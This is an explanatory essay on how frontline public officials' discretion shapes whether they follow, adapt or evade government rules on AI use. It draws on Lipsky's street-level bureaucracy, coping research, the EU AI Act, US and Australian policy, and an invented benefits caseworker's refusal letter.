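# How frontline officials' discretion shapes compliance with government rules on AI use

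## Frontline discretion and the duties that AI rules create

Governments use artificial intelligence (AI) to score benefit claims and to flag children who may be at risk, and public employees use chatbots such as ChatGPT to draft emails, reports and letters. Many governments have responded with rules for their staff. An AI use rule is any law, policy or guideline on whether and how public employees may use AI at work. Legislators and senior managers write these rules, but caseworkers, police officers and teachers have to apply them, often under time pressure. These frontline officials decide case by case what the rules mean in practice.

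Frontline officials, whom scholars call street-level bureaucrats, deal directly with people or their cases and decide what those people get or suffer. They matter because they have discretion, which is the room to choose between courses of action. For example, a police officer can warn someone or arrest them, and a benefits caseworker can refuse a claim today or give the applicant another two weeks to find a missing document. When a rule about AI applies to their work, some officials adopt it as its writers intended, some adapt it to fit the work, and some evade it.

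### How routines become policy

Michael Lipsky, an American political scientist, outlined the standard account of this kind of work in a conference paper, *Toward a Theory of Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1969), and developed it fully in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980). In the book, he tries to explain why schools, police departments and welfare offices so often act against their own rules. He looks for the cause in working conditions, and believes most officials when they say they are doing the best they can.

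Frontline officials nearly always have more cases than they can handle properly. Lipsky describes legal-aid lawyers who were responsible for 80 to 100 clients but worked actively on about a dozen, and a court that dealt with 72 percent of its cases in a minute or less each. Extra staff bring less relief than one would expect, because a better service attracts people who had stayed away, much as new lanes on the Long Island Expressway filled up with new commuters.

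Officials also work towards vague or conflicting goals. A welfare office is expected to support people's incomes and reduce their dependency. The police are expected to keep order and enforce the law, which may sometimes require opposite actions. Legislatures often leave agencies to deal with these conflicts. Officials who cannot do everything and have no agreed ranking of priorities have to make a private one.

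Supervisors can do little to correct that ranking because they see so little of the work. Interviews take place in private, and the official writes the record that a manager would later use to judge the decision. Managers therefore rely on what they can count, which may mean very little (a rise in arrests can reflect better policing or more crime), and staff adjust their work to those measures. Lipsky cites the sociologist Peter Blau, who found that employment counsellors turned to the easiest clients once their agency began to judge counsellors on job placements. Clients are not much of a check either, since most have nowhere else to go and an agency therefore loses little by disappointing them.

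Under these conditions officials invent routines. They sort people into a few familiar types, ask standard questions, save their best efforts for some clients and expect less of themselves with the rest. In two legal-aid offices that Lipsky discusses, lawyers interrupted their clients about ten times in an average 35-minute interview, largely to keep them to the order of the intake forms. Lipsky concludes that the combined routines of all these officials are the policy that people actually experience. Hupe (2013) writes more generally in *Dimensions of Discretion* that public policies get their final form and substance at the street level.

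One of Lipsky's cases shows how a rule meant to remove discretion can fail. In December 1968 the Boston Housing Authority, under federal pressure to racially integrate its housing projects, took the choice of project away from its staff. Applicants would receive offers only in the three projects with the highest vacancy rates, and anyone who turned these down would go to the bottom of the list. Many employees disliked the plan and wanted to go on helping their traditional clientele, elderly white people in the better projects. They told favoured applicants how to qualify as emergencies and read the exception clauses very generously. Files went missing so often that an employee could help someone by finding theirs. Local managers failed to report vacancies. The plan failed even though the rule stayed in force. Both the employees' preferences and their heavy workload were necessary for this,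 since an office with time to check would have caught much of this behaviour.

This evidence is old and comes from American cities. Lipsky also warned that the analysis fits badly where the working conditions he described are absent, for example in a small welfare office with enough staff. Staff shortages, at least, persist. The Roosevelt Institute, an American think tank, reported in 2025 that office assistants and eligibility workers had some of the highest vacancy rates in state and local government after the pandemic, and that in states like Hawaii one in four public jobs was vacant. Lipsky's treatment of managers has held up less well. *Street Level Bureaucracy and the Corrupted World of Management* argues that senior managers' own choices help create the shortages and confusion that frontline staff must cope with. The Russell Sage Foundation, which publishes Lipsky's book, adds in its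 description of the expanded edition that managers have since found ways to bring frontline work closer to agency goals. Both points apply to AI. A manager who bans the free chatbot and supplies no alternative has helped cause the evasion that follows, and could also do something to reduce it.

### Discretion that rules grant and discretion that weak supervision leaves

The legal scholar Kenneth Culp Davis wrote in 1969 that public officers have discretion wherever the effective limits on their power leave them free to choose between action and inaction. *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance* (Goldsmith and Yang, 2025) starts from this definition. The word "effective" matters because it means officials can have discretion that the rules don't grant. A benefits regulation may let a caseworker extend a deadline for "good cause", which is discretion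 she can use openly. The regulation may also require her to read the whole file before refusing a claim, but if nobody ever checks, she has discretion over that too.

An agency that dislikes a choice its rules give officials can amend the rules. If officials have the choice because supervision is weak, adding rules changes little until somebody checks the work, and it can make matters worse. Lipsky found that welfare regulations were so long and so often revised that staff could follow only the most basic ones, which left officials free to invoke the rest when it suited them.

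Scholars disagree about whether technology narrows officials' discretion by automating decisions or widens it by giving them better information. Goldsmith and Yang argue that AI mostly moves discretion between levels of an organisation. That seems plausible, because whoever sets the score above which a claim gets a fraud check is making a choice that caseworkers used to make claim by claim. But their paper is conceptual, with a few illustrative cases, so it cannot establish how often this happens or who usually gains discretion.

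### Tools the agency wants used and tools the official wants to use

A decision-support tool is a system supplied by the agency that scores, ranks or recommends, while an official makes the decision. The agency wants officials to use it. For *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (2021), Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues spent eight months in a child-welfare agency in the American Midwest that served about 900 families. The agency used four algorithms daily to help assess matters such as how stable a foster placement would be and whether a child was at risk of sex trafficking.

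Caseworkers in that position may resist the tool and ignore a sound warning, perhaps because the score doesn't account for which services the county can offer. Or they may defer to it too much. Researchers call it automation bias when people follow a machine's advice even though other information available to them shows it is wrong. The usual safeguard is human oversight, which requires that a person check an AI output and be able to reject it. A decision that departs from the recommendation is called an override. Lipsky had already described officials who "rubber-stamp" other people's judgments to avoid forming their own. Accepting a score takes even less time than accepting a colleague's report, so the workload that produced that habit should also lead caseworkers to defer to the tool.

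An official with forty letters to write has an obvious reason to use a general chatbot, but the agency may forbid it. *Shadow AI* is the use of AI tools for work without the employer's approval, whether or not a rule forbids it. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026), a survey of public sector professionals in four regions, found that 65 percent of its European respondents used generative AI, which produces text or images on request, while 19 percent said their organisation had adopted it. Across all four regions, frontline workers used it slightly more than their colleagues did (71 against 64 percent) and were less aware of the guidelines. The gap between the two European figures does not measure rule-breaking, because an employer may tolerate a tool it has never formally adopted, and some respondents will not know what their employer has bought.

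The line between the two situations can blur. If an agency licenses a chatbot and presses its staff to use it, there is again a danger that they will defer to it too much. It is still risky to apply findings from one situation to the other, because the same caseworker may routinely override a risk score and send out a chatbot's text without reading it. The agency can also usually compare its own tool's recommendations with the decisions that followed, whereas a chatbot on a private phone leaves no record in the agency's files.

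### Four duties and one refusal letter

AI use rules vary in wording, but most impose four duties. Officials must use only approved tools, keep protected data out, disclose or record their use of AI, and check the output. An approved tool is an AI product that the employer has cleared for stated uses and data. Protected data are details that the law or the agency shields, such as names, health records and incomes.

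An invented case shows how much discretion these duties leave to officials. Marta is a caseworker in a county benefits office. Mr Hale has applied for help with his rent and sent pay slips for two of the last three months. The programme's rules allow her to refuse the claim for missing proof or extend the deadline for good cause. She decides to refuse. The refusal letter must give the reason, cite the rule and state that Mr Hale has sixty days to appeal. She wants to use a chatbot to draft it.

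The county has approved one AI assistant, for internal correspondence only. Marta adopts the duty to use approved tools if she writes the refusal letter to Mr Hale herself or asks whether the approval can cover it. She adapts the duty if she uses the assistant because she considers a draft internal until she signs it. She evades it if she types the request into a free chatbot on her own phone. Her reading of "internal" has some basis. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* reports that frontline use clustered in emails, documents, reports and minutes, and that direct work with the public was the least common use in every profession. A refusal letter belongs to both groups, because it is paperwork for Marta but also the decision Mr Hale receives.

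The duty to keep protected data out of an AI tool also requires judgement. Marta complies if she asks for a letter to "an applicant who sent two of three pay slips" and fills in the details by hand, and she evades the duty if she pastes in the whole file. But suppose she deletes the applicant's name and case number and leaves in the employer, the street and the daughter's illness. She may sincerely believe that she has made the text anonymous, even though many neighbours in a small town could identify him from it.

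The duty to record AI use depends on what counts as use. If the assistant wrote the letter, Marta should note in the file which tool she used and for what. If she wrote it and the assistant only corrected the grammar, she may decide that there is nothing to record, while her colleague may decide the opposite. Some offices would end up adding a standard sentence about AI to every letter, including those written without it. An official who broke the rule on approved tools by using the forbidden chatbot on her phone also has good reason to break the recording rule, because an honest entry would reveal the first breach.

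Checking the output takes the most time and is the hardest duty for anyone else to observe. The Roosevelt Institute recounts that when journalists asked a chatbot piloted by New York City whether an employer could take a cut of a worker's tips, it said yes, although federal law forbids this. Newer models make fewer such mistakes, but a reader can't tell from a fluent letter whether its appeal deadline came from the regulation or was made up. Marta can evade the duty just by clicking "reviewed". To adopt it, she has to compare the facts with the file and the rule with the regulation, and make sure that the reason in the letter is her own. If the draft adds that Mr Hale's income is too high, which she never considered, the letter gives a ground for refusal that nobody has decided on.

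An official who adapts a rule may serve its purpose better than one who follows it exactly. For example, Marta may check the stated reason, the cited rule and the deadline in every letter against their sources, but skim the courtesies. This would break a policy that told her to read every word with equal care, but it probably catches more of the errors that could hurt someone.

### Real and paper compliance

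Real compliance means doing what a rule exists to achieve, while paper compliance produces only the required form, label or signature. Suppose the county now approves its assistant for letters to applicants. Marta uses it, leaves out the applicant's name, records the use, ticks "output reviewed" and sends the letter after reading only the first paragraph. The letter gives Mr Hale thirty days to appeal instead of sixty. On day forty he finds the missing pay slip, sees the deadline in the letter and gives up. Marta's colleague checks every line of a similar draft and corrects the deadline, but forgets to record that she used AI. An auditor who saw only the forms would pass Marta and reprimand her colleague.

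The forms are still useful. If the county later learns that the assistant invents deadlines, it will need the record of use to find the other letters. But managers are mistaken when they treat the form as proof that the check was done. Lipsky argued that many controls of this kind supply only a "veneer of accountability". Records can help ensure that staff follow a procedure, he argued, but they cannot show that the action suited the case, partly because officials write them sketchily and with later criticism in mind.

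Compliance on paper can also hide a practice that officials think is right. Lipsky describes American veterans' hospitals whose rules barred doctors from treating outpatients, except for services such as tests before an expected admission. Doctors put many patients in this "pre-bedcare" category, but very few were ever admitted. The hospitals later began to allow outpatient treatment openly. In one hospital, the new programme took in 148 patients in its first five months, including 51 straight from pre-bedcare, and the pre-bedcare list fell from 122 to 73. Lipsky infers that doctors had been using the category to cover for outpatient treatment. The numbers fit that explanation, though they come from a single hospital. An agency that approves a chatbot after a long ban can expect something similar. Recorded use will jump, but the records will not show how much of the increase is new use and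 how much is use that staff had not previously reported.

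## What the written rules demand and how precise they are

National governments address most of their rules on AI use to agencies. Caseworkers usually encounter these rules after their employer has turned them into a staff policy, a training course or a box to tick. Those versions can keep the vague phrases in the original rules. If lawmakers leave an agency to decide what counts as proper oversight, and the agency copies the phrase into its own policy, the caseworker ends up deciding what it means.

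In April 2025, the US Office of Management and Budget, which sets management rules for the federal government, issued memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). It directs federal agencies to adopt AI faster but keep safeguards for uses that could seriously affect people. The memorandum does not bind states or counties, so an office like Marta's needs rules from elsewhere.

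The European Union's AI Act covers public and private bodies. It distinguishes providers, which develop AI systems, from deployers, which use them, so a benefits office that buys a risk-scoring tool is a deployer. Most of the office's duties concern "high-risk" systems, which include tools for assessing who qualifies for public benefits. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law that took effect in July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties, partly because the technical standards were late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for tools of this kind.

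### Which uses fall under the strict rules

Vought reserved the strictest American requirements for "high-impact" AI, whose output "serves as a principal basis" for decisions that significantly affect people's rights, safety or access to things like housing and government services. For these uses, an agency must test the tool beforehand, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train its operators, provide human oversight, offer people a review or appeal, and take feedback from users and the public. Agencies had until April 2026 to document all this, and they must stop using any tool that does not meet the requirements.

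Agencies must presume that certain uses of AI are high-impact, such as deciding benefit claims, detecting benefit fraud and producing police risk assessments of individuals. An agency can rebut the presumption in writing if it concludes that the AI output is not a principal basis for the decision.

Whether that conclusion is right depends on how officials use the output. Suppose an agency reports that its fraud score is only one of several factors that caseworkers consider. If caseworkers have no time for the other factors and accept the score in nearly every case, it has become a principal basis in practice. Under the memorandum, a use can count as high-impact even if a person oversees the decision, and the agency's chief AI officer can reopen the classification at any time. But to correct a wrong classification, someone first has to find out how caseworkers use the score.

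The chief AI officer may also waive a requirement for a high-impact tool if meeting it would increase the overall risk or create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The agency must normally publish a summary of the waiver and its justification. Small, temporary pilots are exempt as well, once the officer has certified them. An official in a pilot may therefore be using a tool that has not gone through the usual tests, and needs to know this to judge how carefully to check it.

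### Which tools officials may use

The easiest rule for an official to follow is a ban with exceptions that someone else grants. Irish government guidelines from May 2025 come close to this. In *GenAI in the public sector*, the legal scholar Sanchez-Graells quotes their recommendation that departments restrict access to generative AI tools by default and allow it "only as an exception based on an appropriate approved business case". Under the guidelines, staff should not use the tools until their department has assessed the risks, written a usage policy and made them aware of safe use. Managers decide what makes a business case "appropriate". A caseworker needs to know only whether her department has adopted the default restriction, which the guidelines recommend but do not require, and whether it has approved a business case.

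A Dutch rule from the same period leaves much more to the individual official. Guidance that the Ministry of Infrastructure and Water Management updated on 31 December 2024 contained a provisional rule for central government on generative AI tools, such as ChatGPT, that were not covered by a government contract. Using them was "in principle not permitted" where it risked breaking the law, unless the provider and the user "demonstrably comply" with the law. A caseworker can check whether her ministry has a contract with OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, but she can hardly check whether OpenAI complies with copyright law. Copyright and privacy were the two concerns behind the rule.

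Sanchez-Graells welcomes both defaults because they require an organisation to assess the tools before using them, but concedes that governments will find a general prohibition difficult to monitor and enforce. A default ban also does nothing to reduce the official's workload of forty letters.

Vought took nearly the opposite approach and encouraged federal staff to "embrace AI adoption at all levels". The memorandum asked each agency to write its own policy on acceptable use by the end of December 2025, with safeguards against "undue risk", and set no general rule on chatbots. Federal employees doing similar work in different agencies may therefore be under different rules.

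Australia also leaves the choice to agencies. The Australian Government's *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* (2025), whose second version took effect on 15 December 2025, requires each agency to develop a strategic approach to adopting AI. But according to APS Academy, which trains Australian public servants, agencies must communicate their position so that staff have "clear direction". How clear that direction is will depend on each agency's wording.

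Many American police officers may have no direction on using AI tools their agency has not approved. In *Are your employees using AI tools you haven’t approved?*, Handlogten (2026), a retired public safety lieutenant, describes searching for published guidance on this "shadow AI" in policing. He found none from state attorneys general, the state offices that manage access to criminal justice databases, or fusion centres, where agencies share intelligence. The FBI's security policy for criminal justice data, dated June 2026, contains the phrase "artificial intelligence" once, in a passage on malware. This was one person's search, and general rules on criminal records probably already forbid officers from pasting them into a public chatbot. But if Handlogten is right, nobody above the police agency has decided whether an officer may use a free chatbot to tidy up a report that contains no names.

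Two state police agencies do have internal rules, but they restrict different kinds of shadow AI. According to Handlogten, the Washington State Patrol bars unauthorised AI applications on its own devices, while the Illinois State Police forbids its staff to enter criminal justice or personal information into any public AI system. An officer who uses a free chatbot on a personal phone stays within the Washington wording, but she breaks the Illinois rule if she types in a suspect's details. The Illinois rule would not stop her from using an unapproved tool for text without such details. An agency needs both rules if it wants to keep unapproved tools off its devices and protected information out of public AI systems.

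### Protected data and records of use

General guidance from the technology offices of New Jersey, New York and Washington, as Handlogten summarises it, warns state staff against entering anything sensitive or non-public into publicly available chatbots. "Non-public" is easier to apply than "sensitive". Mr Hale's file is not public, so Marta may not enter any of it into the chatbot. To apply "sensitive", she would have to decide whether his street and his daughter's illness are still sensitive once she has removed his name. New York allows exceptions if leaders approve and there is a clear understanding of how the tool handles the data. An employee can ask whether her director has approved a tool, but it is much less clear who in a benefits office understands how a commercial chatbot stores text, or how anyone would show that they do.

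The AI Act's rule on input data concerns quality rather than confidentiality, which separate European data protection law covers. The European Commission's online text of *Article 26* requires deployers who control a high-risk system's input data to ensure that it is "relevant and sufficiently representative" for the system's purpose. A caseworker who leaves fields blank to save time might undermine this requirement without disclosing anything.

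Duties to record AI use also fall mainly on agencies. Most American federal agencies must publish an inventory of their AI uses every year. Under the AI Act, deployers of high-risk systems will have to keep any automatic logs under their control for at least six months, and tell people when such a system makes or helps to make decisions about them. Inventories and logs have the advantage of not relying on busy officials to remember to write something down, but they leave out a good deal. An inventory can show that an office has a scoring tool, and a log can show that the tool scored a particular claim, but neither shows how much weight the official gave the score. Some governments, including Washington State and the city of Everett, require officials to label AI-assisted documents so that individual uses are recorded.

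Even what counts as AI can be unclear to a frontline official. Vought repeats a statutory definition of "AI system" that excludes common commercial products with AI embedded in them, "such as a word processor". But the memorandum also applies to any system function that relies on AI. A federal employee whose word processor offers to redraft a paragraph could therefore argue either that she has used AI or that she hasn't.

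Lawmakers can write more precise rules, as Article 26 does for police who use biometric identification, such as facial recognition, on recorded material to search for a suspect. The police must request authorisation from a judge, or from an administrative authority whose decisions courts can review, either in advance or within 48 hours. They must also document each use in the police file and report on their use every year. An inspector could check most of this by comparing two dates in the file. But officers still have to interpret some of the terms. They need no authorisation for the initial identification of a potential suspect if it rests on "objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the offence". They also may not take a decision that harms someone legally "based solely on the output" of the system. An officer with a facial match and a vague witness statement has to decide whether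 a decision that relies on both would still be based "solely" on the match.

### What counts as checking the output

The texts are least exact about the duty to check. Vought requires human oversight, intervention and accountability "suitable for high-impact use cases" but does not define "suitable". One agency might give a second caseworker half an hour to reopen the file, another might add a button marked "reviewed", and both could call this suitable oversight. The training requirement is a little more precise, since training must be periodic and specific to the tool.

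The national wording is loose because the same memorandum covers both benefit claims and safety equipment. It gives the example of an automatic safety mechanism that has to act immediately to prevent harm, where requiring a person to approve the action first would make no sense. A fixed rule of, say, ten minutes of review per case would be absurd for that mechanism and perhaps too little for a complicated benefits file. But an agency that runs a single tool for a single kind of claim could specify what a reviewer has to open and compare.

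The AI Act comes closer to describing the conditions for a real check. Deployers must assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows that the July 2026 amendments left this sentence unchanged. If a caseworker has to explain every override to her supervisor but never an acceptance, she has formal authority to reject a score but a strong incentive not to use it.

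"Support" could be just as useful if it included enough time. However, Article 26 also preserves the deployer's "freedom to organise its own resources and activities" when it arranges oversight. An agency would therefore decide how many cases each reviewer handles, unless a regulator or court reads "necessary support" strictly. This is an important gap because Lipsky saw caseload as a main reason officials rubber-stamp other people's judgments. Ben Green's review of oversight policies centres on a related doubt about whether people can provide the oversight that such rules assume.

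The European Commission's online text of *Article 14* deals with the design of the tool. It requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a way that enables the people overseeing them to "properly understand" their capacities and limitations, and to "remain aware" of automation bias. Awareness is a modest aim, because a caseworker can know that people trust scores too much and still trust the one in front of her, especially if the tool has been right all week.

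Article 4 already requires organisations to address AI literacy, roughly the knowledge people need to use AI sensibly, and it covers ordinary chatbots as well as high-risk tools. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 4 AI literacy* reproduces the original wording, under which providers and deployers had to ensure "to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. Since July 2026 they have had to take measures to support its development. The European Union argued that the stricter duty did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller enterprises in particular. AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) explains that employers must still act but need not guarantee that every individual reaches a certain level. Under the old wording, somebody could ask whether Marta knew enough to notice an invented appeal deadline. A benefits office can now probably comply by offering a decent course,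 whether or not it teaches her to notice such errors.

Australia, by contrast, plans to expand training. The first version of its policy, in force from September 2024, "strongly recommended" staff training but did not require it, iTnews reported in *Gov agencies have six months to disclose how they use AI*. In November 2025 the government published a plan to give every public servant foundational training in the safe use of generative AI (Mitchell 2025, *New AI roadmap to modernise Australian public service*).

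### What comparisons of rule texts have found

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, reviewed official guidelines from 14 countries, academic literature and case studies for *Generative AI experimentation in government* (2026). It found that guidelines were widespread but "highly fragmented and uneven", and that this led to risk aversion or inconsistent practices. Plausibly, a cautious official who reads a phrase like "in principle not permitted" may avoid even harmless uses, while a confident one may assume that the exception covers her. Reading the guidelines cannot establish that their wording causes either reaction; researchers would have to compare similar officials who work under clearer and vaguer rules.

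More importantly for compliance, the review found that few governments systematically measured the performance or impact of generative AI, or whether anyone followed the guidelines. Yet other OECD figures show that 30 of 36 member countries have at least one body responsible for governing AI in the public sector, and that 32 report training programmes. A UK minister said in late 2026 that the government does not centrally track which AI models departments use. Departments may well keep their own lists, but without a central one it is hard to see how anyone could tell whether staff across government use only approved tools.

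Australia is a rare case where we can check whether agencies themselves comply with a simple written duty. Its policy gave them six months to publish an AI transparency statement, a public document on how they use AI. In November 2025, more than a year after the policy took effect, Pan, Gong and colleagues (2026) searched the websites of 173 federal bodies for *The Creation and Analysis of Government AI Transparency Statements in Australia*. They found statements for 101 and none for the other 72. The true number of missing statements may be smaller, because some agencies share one. For example, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Artificial intelligence transparency statement* also covers nine other agencies, and a search of those agencies' own websites might miss it. Even so, many agencies appear not to have met the requirement.

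Pan and colleagues then sorted all 2,923 sentences in the statements by topic. Every statement discussed compliance with regulations and 92 percent described some kind of monitoring, but only 74 percent covered effects on the public and 41 percent defined AI. The missing definitions matter because agencies can define AI narrowly. The Australian Taxation Office does not count rules-based analytics as AI, and the American memorandum excludes systems that follow only human-defined rules. Pan and colleagues point out that an agency could derive rules from data with a statistical model, freeze them, and leave the resulting system out of its statement, although it may carry the same risks as the model. A caseworker who sees a warning on her screen can't tell which kind of system produced it, so she may not know whether the AI rules apply.

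The statements often say that humans oversee AI, but they give little detail. Services Australia, which pays welfare benefits, wrote that it did not use AI to process claims and that "final decisions or actions are made by a human". That wording would be true whether an official spent an hour on a file or clicked "accept" after five seconds. Pan and colleagues found similar assurances throughout the social services, but the statements generally lacked review procedures or figures on how often staff intervened.

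Many agencies also listed Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into ordinary office software. Pan and colleagues argue that buying such a product through official channels can deal with data security but does not settle what staff will delegate to it, such as summarising a sensitive briefing. An official may follow the rule on approved tools and still send out a summary she has not checked. The current version of the policy, which took effect just after Pan and colleagues collected their sample, may produce fuller statements because it requires agencies to make someone accountable for AI uses and to act on the risks of each one.

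The law firm Arnold & Porter noted in November 2026 that an executive order of 29 September had directed American federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" for AI, without changing the legal definition. A researcher who searches only for "artificial intelligence" may now miss new federal rules and mistake the change of term for a gap in the rules. The FBI policy that Handlogten searched is older than the order, so the order does not affect that finding.

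Even a complete collection of rules would reveal little about what officials do. Rule texts show which choices an official may make openly and where she has to decide what a word means, but not what she decides. A vague word like "sensitive" may cause no trouble in an office where colleagues agreed long ago that it covers street names. A precise rule can fail completely, as the Boston Housing Authority found when it specified which projects its staff could offer.

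## Theories of why officials follow, adapt or break rules

Researchers disagree about why one frontline official follows a rule that a colleague bends or ignores. Some attribute the difference to workload, others to loyalty towards clients, the example of colleagues or the fear of getting caught. Part of the disagreement comes from the researchers' own disciplines. Chang and Brewer (2022) found that researchers from different disciplines tend to interpret officials' behaviour differently.

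Most of these theories are older than ChatGPT and come from research on welfare, policing or child protection, so applying them to rules on AI use involves some guesswork. They also matter only if officials still have choices to make, and some scholars have argued that technology takes those choices away.

### Whether technology removes discretion

Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis made the best-known case for this view in 2002. Luo (2024) explains in *Street-Level Bureaucratic Responses to Government Technology* that they saw large agencies moving away from structures that depend on frontline judgement. In some areas, frontline officials had already disappeared. The key people were now system designers, legal experts and analysts, whom Bovens and Zouridis called system-level bureaucrats. For example, when a computer calculates student grants from applicants' age and income, the people who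 write the formula settle every case in advance, and no official decides cases individually.

If all agencies were heading this way, governments would do better to regulate the people who design and buy the software than to tell caseworkers how to use AI.

Other scholars replied that computers can also help officials use their judgement. In 2015, Aurélien Buffat called the two positions "curtailment" and "enablement". In Goldsmith and Yang's summary, the case for enablement is that computers can give officials better information, and that much social work is too complex for any system to capture in full. One of their examples is SALER, a program that does the routine searching for possible irregularities in public purchasing in the Spanish region of Valencia. It warns civil servants, who decide what to make of each warning.

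Goldsmith and Yang cite Buffat and a 2018 article by Busch and Henriksen for the conclusion that both effects occur, depending on the task. Luo cites the same Busch and Henriksen article for the ways digital technology replaces human discretion, so the article does not only support the enablement side.

The compromise is sensible but hard to test, because officials can still use discretion without anyone seeing it. Goldsmith and Yang describe a 2007 study by Jorna and Wagenaar of a computer system for allocating subsidies in the Netherlands. The system recorded what officials decided but not how much discretion they had used, so a manager who looked only at its data could easily have concluded that they had none left.

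Luo's master's thesis, a systematic review of this literature, found limited empirical support for the shift to system-level bureaucracy, which Luo calls "largely theoretical". Luo expects the shift to be easier in large agencies that process standard cases than in organisations that rely heavily on human judgement. Child welfare work relies heavily on such judgement. In *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, Saxena and Guha (2023) report from two years of fieldwork in an American agency that caseworkers had to collect the family information the algorithms needed and do extra "repair work" when the algorithms disrupted decisions or procedures. A caseworker who chooses how to describe a family on the form has some influence over the algorithm's score.

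Young, Bullock and Lecy, in *Artificial Discretion as a Tool of Governance*, define discretion as carrying out tasks that require nontrivial decisions, which means that software can exercise it too. They compare this "artificial discretion" with human discretion as tasks become less specific and their environment more complex. They argue that artificial discretion can handle more cases, cost less and improve quality, but that it raises serious concerns about fairness, manageability and political acceptance. The definition is useful because it lets an agency consider one task at a time. Software needs little discretion to check whether an applicant has sent three pay slips, but much more to judge whether a daughter's illness is "good cause" for extending a deadline.

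Chatbots that officials choose themselves fit Bovens and Zouridis's account poorly. Their argument works when an agency chooses the system, builds its rules into it and puts every case through it. Marta, the invented caseworker who has to write a refusal letter, decides for herself whether to open the free chatbot on her phone, which facts to give it and what to do with the answer. If the answer is that the daughter's illness is no excuse, she can describe the illness more sympathetically and ask again. The chatbot's maker has shaped its answers but has not programmed in the county's rules on help with rent.

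Goldsmith and Yang think this back-and-forth may make decisions more informed and easier to trace, but the agency cannot trace a conversation on Marta's own phone.

Young and colleagues wrote for public managers who are deciding whether to introduce AI. With a private chatbot, the caseworker makes that decision. If Marta asks the chatbot whether she should refuse the claim and accepts its answer, she has given up her discretion without any manager's agreement. Some power may still move to designers, because thousands of caseworkers who ask the same chatbot may get similar advice. But these designers work for a private company, and no agency has asked them to make policy. An approved assistant loaded with the agency's own rules and letter templates is closer to what Bovens and Zouridis described.

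### Coping with the workload

Officials who still have choices may use them mainly to cope with the daily pressures of their work. This idea goes back to Lipsky. Tummers, Bekkers and colleagues (2015) turned it into a classification in *Coping During Public Service Delivery*, based on a review of research published between 1981 and 2014. They define coping as what officials do when working with clients to master, tolerate or reduce the demands and conflicts they face every day.

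*Street-level bureaucrats help clients, even in difficult circumstances* (Tummers, 2015) illustrates three types of behaviour towards clients. Officials move towards clients when they put in extra effort or bend rules for them, like a social worker who gave an unemployed client her own money for food. They move away from clients when they avoid them or ration contact, like a police officer who tells a visitor the office is busy and asks them to come back tomorrow. They move against clients when they confront them, for instance by becoming aggressive or applying rules rigidly, like a teacher who sends students to the office the moment they use a phone in class.

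Following a rule strictly can be a form of coping. An overworked official may obey an AI rule to the letter because that is the quickest way to end a conversation. For example, an applicant who cannot understand a legal letter might ask for a simpler version. The caseworker could reply that the policy forbids her to use AI for outside correspondence and offer no other help. This would comply with the policy but leave the applicant still unable to understand the letter.

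The same pressure could lead a colleague to paste the letter into an unapproved chatbot and hand over a plain version within a minute. Coping theory therefore doesn't predict that busy officials will always break AI rules, but it does suggest which duties they will neglect first. When caseloads rise, we should expect officials to stop checking drafts long before they stop ticking "output reviewed". If so, giving officials more time per case would improve real compliance more than a stricter policy would.

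Tummers concludes from the review that most frontline officials move towards clients. This behaviour made up 69 percent of the coping behaviour in the studies for teachers and 57 percent for healthcare professionals. The figures do not support the conclusion for social workers and police officers, the two groups most relevant to AI rules on benefits and policing. Among social workers, moving away from clients was slightly more common than moving towards them (40 against 38 percent), and among police officers, moving against clients was most common (41 percent). These percentages describe what researchers chose to write about, which may differ from what officials do most often.

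A newer review, *Revisiting coping mechanisms on the street-level* (2025), covers 165 studies and adds a fourth family, "moving with clients", in which officials deliberately involve clients in the service. More importantly for AI rules, most coping behaviour in the review was associated with features of the organisation and its environment. Most of it was unrelated to personal characteristics, which researchers often stress. If half a team uses a forbidden chatbot, its manager should probably examine the team's caseload and software before looking for careless individuals.

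Applying the theory to chatbots extends it slightly. Tummers and colleagues studied what officials do when dealing with clients, and Marta may draft her letter hours after Mr Hale has left. But the letter is part of how the county treats him, and she writes it under the same time pressure as her interviews.

Tummers also describes a case in which official technology failed. Workers who helped Americans sign up for health insurance under the Affordable Care Act had expected a routine job. Computer problems and clients' requests turned them into something like daily caseworkers, and one described eighteen-hour days. Some quit, but many carried on. Such committed staff would probably look for another tool if the approved one didn't meet their clients' needs, so some of an agency's most dedicated people could be among those who break its AI rules.

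### Putting the client before the rule

Steven Maynard-Moody and Michael Musheno have argued for decades that researchers pay too much attention to control. In their chapter *'Playing the rules'* (2022, first printed in 2015), they describe a dominant "state-agent" narrative in which officials implement policy and managers try to limit their discretion. They do not reject this narrative, but they think it misses how officials understand their own work.

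Maynard-Moody and Musheno's alternative, the "citizen-agent" narrative, draws on the stories that officials tell. The data collection *Justice in the Delivery of Government Services* contains stories, interviews and questionnaires gathered from police officers, teachers and vocational rehabilitation counsellors in American cities between 1996 and 1999. The researchers wanted to know how these officials decided what was fair in an individual case. Maynard-Moody and Musheno find it ironic that officials can make the state work for clients by refusing to implement policy faithfully.

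An official who thinks this way will ask whether a tool helps the person in front of her before she asks whether her employer has approved it. Her compliance may vary from one client to the next. Marta might put Mr Hale's file into a chatbot to look for an exemption that could save his claim, then cite the AI policy to refuse the same help to an applicant who has been rude to her. Maynard-Moody and Musheno recognise this danger and ask how "playing the rules" produces both local equities and inequities. Loyalty to clients can also make an official stricter than her employer. If Marta worries about Mr Hale's privacy, she may keep his daughter's illness out of the county's own assistant even though the policy allows her to enter it.

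Researchers can tell the workload and loyalty explanations apart by looking at when officials use forbidden chatbots and for which clients. If workload drives use, it should rise in busy weeks for all clients, whereas if loyalty does, use should depend much more on who the client is. The stories from the 1990s can't show which explanation is right, and people also tend to give themselves good motives when they talk about their own rule-breaking.

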